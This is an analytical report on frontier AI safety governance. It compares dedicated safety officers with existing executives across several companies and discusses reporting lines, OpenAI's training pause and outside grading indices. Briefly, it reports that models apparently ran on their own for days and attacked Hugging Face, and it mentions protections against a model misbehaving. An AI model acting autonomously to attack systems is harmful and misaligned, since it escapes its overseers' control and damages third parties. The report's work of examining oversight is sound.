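Microsoft lists no biologists among its Sensitive Uses reviewers, so critics can also say that existing bodies have expertise in the wrong harms. But Microsoft and Amazon both hire outside specialists. So does OpenAI, whose advisory group can ask for independent opinions, expert attacks on a model or laboratory studies before it makes a recommendation.

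The evidence on expertise is mixed. Amazon's testers left the filters on in their cyber tests of Nova Premier, a mistake that a team working only on frontier evaluations would probably have caught. Yet Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year of its policy, when it had promised a dedicated officer, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The dedicated role did not guarantee good testing, and Anthropic improved only after it reviewed its own work and published the failures.

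Outside experts can establish that a model helps a beginner plan a radiological attack, but someone inside the company has to understand that finding well enough to judge whether a new filter is good enough. OpenAI's arrangement is better here because leaders for each subject work on the question permanently. The executives who make the final decision at OpenAI are not biologists either, but they have more colleagues who can explain the problem to them.

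Another concern is that a frontier model could get too little attention among the thousands of cases that Microsoft's programme handles each year. This seems the weakest of the complaints. Reviewers who see thousands of cases learn to sort them quickly, and a company can review its few frontier models separately, as both Microsoft and Amazon have tried to do. Dedicated officers also have limited attention. Anthropic's officer has to review major contracts and handle non-compliance reports as well as approve models, perhaps while also running the company's scientific work.

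Limited attention is a bigger problem at the most senior level, because the Responsible AI Council meets quarterly and its members run large divisions. Anthropic reduces a similar problem by assessing its models together in one Risk Report, so that the chief executive has to consider them as a whole at least twice a year. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. However, a fast-moving company may make several important decisions between reports, including decisions to use a model internally. Anthropic has to review those decisions in the next report and discuss whether they still look reasonable.

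### Deciders who own the product

The strongest complaint is that existing executives are responsible for the models they judge. Amazon's senior vice president for model development both receives warnings about a model and is responsible for its launch. At Microsoft, a delegate can come from the division that will sell the model.

A dedicated safety role does not remove the conflict if its holder still reports to the executive who approves deployments. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also approves deployments. If the Chief AI Officer is keen to launch, the Director has to tell their own manager that the model is too dangerous. Meta promises the Director enough staff, money and computing power, which helps with testing but doesn't make it easier to challenge a manager. OpenAI's subject leaders report to a head of safety, who is presumably further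 from the sales targets, but the company's leadership then makes the decision.

Banks have faced a similar choice about where to put the person who judges risk. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

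Share returns are a poor measure of catastrophic risk, and careful banks may have been more likely to have their risk officer report directly to the board. Banks also find out fairly often whether their loans were bad, which gives a risk officer a record to point to, while a frontier safety officer may go years without learning whether a refusal was wise. Still, the study is relevant to the choice between existing and dedicated roles, because every bank in the comparison of reporting lines had a risk officer, and the banks differed in whether that officer could reach the board without going through the person whose decisions they were checking.

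By that standard, Microsoft's internal audit and board oversight have some value, although Microsoft has not disclosed whom Natasha Crampton reports to. Anthropic does fairly well, since its board and the Trust receive the internal criticism along with the decision, and the Trust can call for an outside review. Microsoft or Amazon could add an independent reporting line to an existing post as easily as to a new one.

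### Whether dedicated arrangements have stopped anything

Dedicated safety roles do not have a long record of refusing releases. The best evidence comes from August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after judging that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a Critical cyber risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and this was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

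OpenAI's pause shows that a frontier framework can hold back a company under heavy commercial pressure. That is encouraging for Microsoft, whose framework contains a similar promise to pause. The pause is weaker evidence for the value of a dedicated committee. The announcement came from the company, and it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group insisted on the pause or OpenAI's leaders would have ordered it anyway after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but conceded that it had made the work more urgent.

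The episode also showed that a well-staffed process can fall behind, because OpenAI first needed its rules for the most dangerous kind of model before it had finished them. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on the day it disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

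Another dispute was over what the framework required. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cyber risk, and outside experts claimed that the company had failed to add required protections against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face that summer reportedly ran on their own for days, so the protections would seem to apply to them even on OpenAI's reading.

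A rule like this always needs interpreting, and the dedicated arrangements make clear who should do it. Anthropic's officer is explicitly responsible for making judgement calls on what the policy means. OpenAI's group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful model. Microsoft and Amazon have not publicly assigned these jobs to anyone. OpenAI's critics were not satisfied with the company's reading of its framework, but they knew which body should have considered the question.

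A dedicated officer doesn't protect the policy itself from change, either. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to meet whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that a careful developer that stopped by itself might hand the lead to careless ones. The officer who applies the policy's limits also proposes changes to them with the chief executive, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

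Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has reported a model above its threshold, so there is no equivalent test of their executives. The absence of a pause is therefore no reason to fault them or to conclude that their arrangements work.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

The most detailed recent grading leaves out both Microsoft and Amazon. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It used evidence available up to 3 June, including answers to its survey of the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The overall grades are based on a numerical scale on which 4.0 is an A.

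The grades for the four companies whose arrangements appear above were as follows:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |

The other five, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored below 1.

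Anthropic's lead in governance doesn't show that having a named officer earns a company a better grade. Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate, so a company could score well there without telling anyone who approves its releases. The index's risk governance indicator is more relevant, but it is one of four under safety frameworks, and the experts graded that area as a whole.

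The scores may also be biased towards companies that cooperate. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and those five have the highest overall scores. Answering is itself an indicator, and it gives the graders evidence they would otherwise lack. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

The written criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. The institute wants OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, though its summary does not cite an occasion when they used it. It found that the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority". Unclear authority, the main weakness of Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, therefore also occurs among companies with dedicated safety roles.

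Two other comparisons do include Microsoft and Amazon. In December 2025, METR checked twelve published frameworks for nine common elements and found accountability provisions in all twelve. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so Microsoft's half-sentence on board oversight counts the same as Anthropic's page of duties. Eight of the frameworks set conditions for halting development, including Microsoft's but not Amazon's.

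*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was much stricter, giving twelve developers' frameworks a median score of about 18 per cent. That score combines governance with testing and safeguards. Scores were low across the group, so a dedicated role is not enough to earn a good mark.
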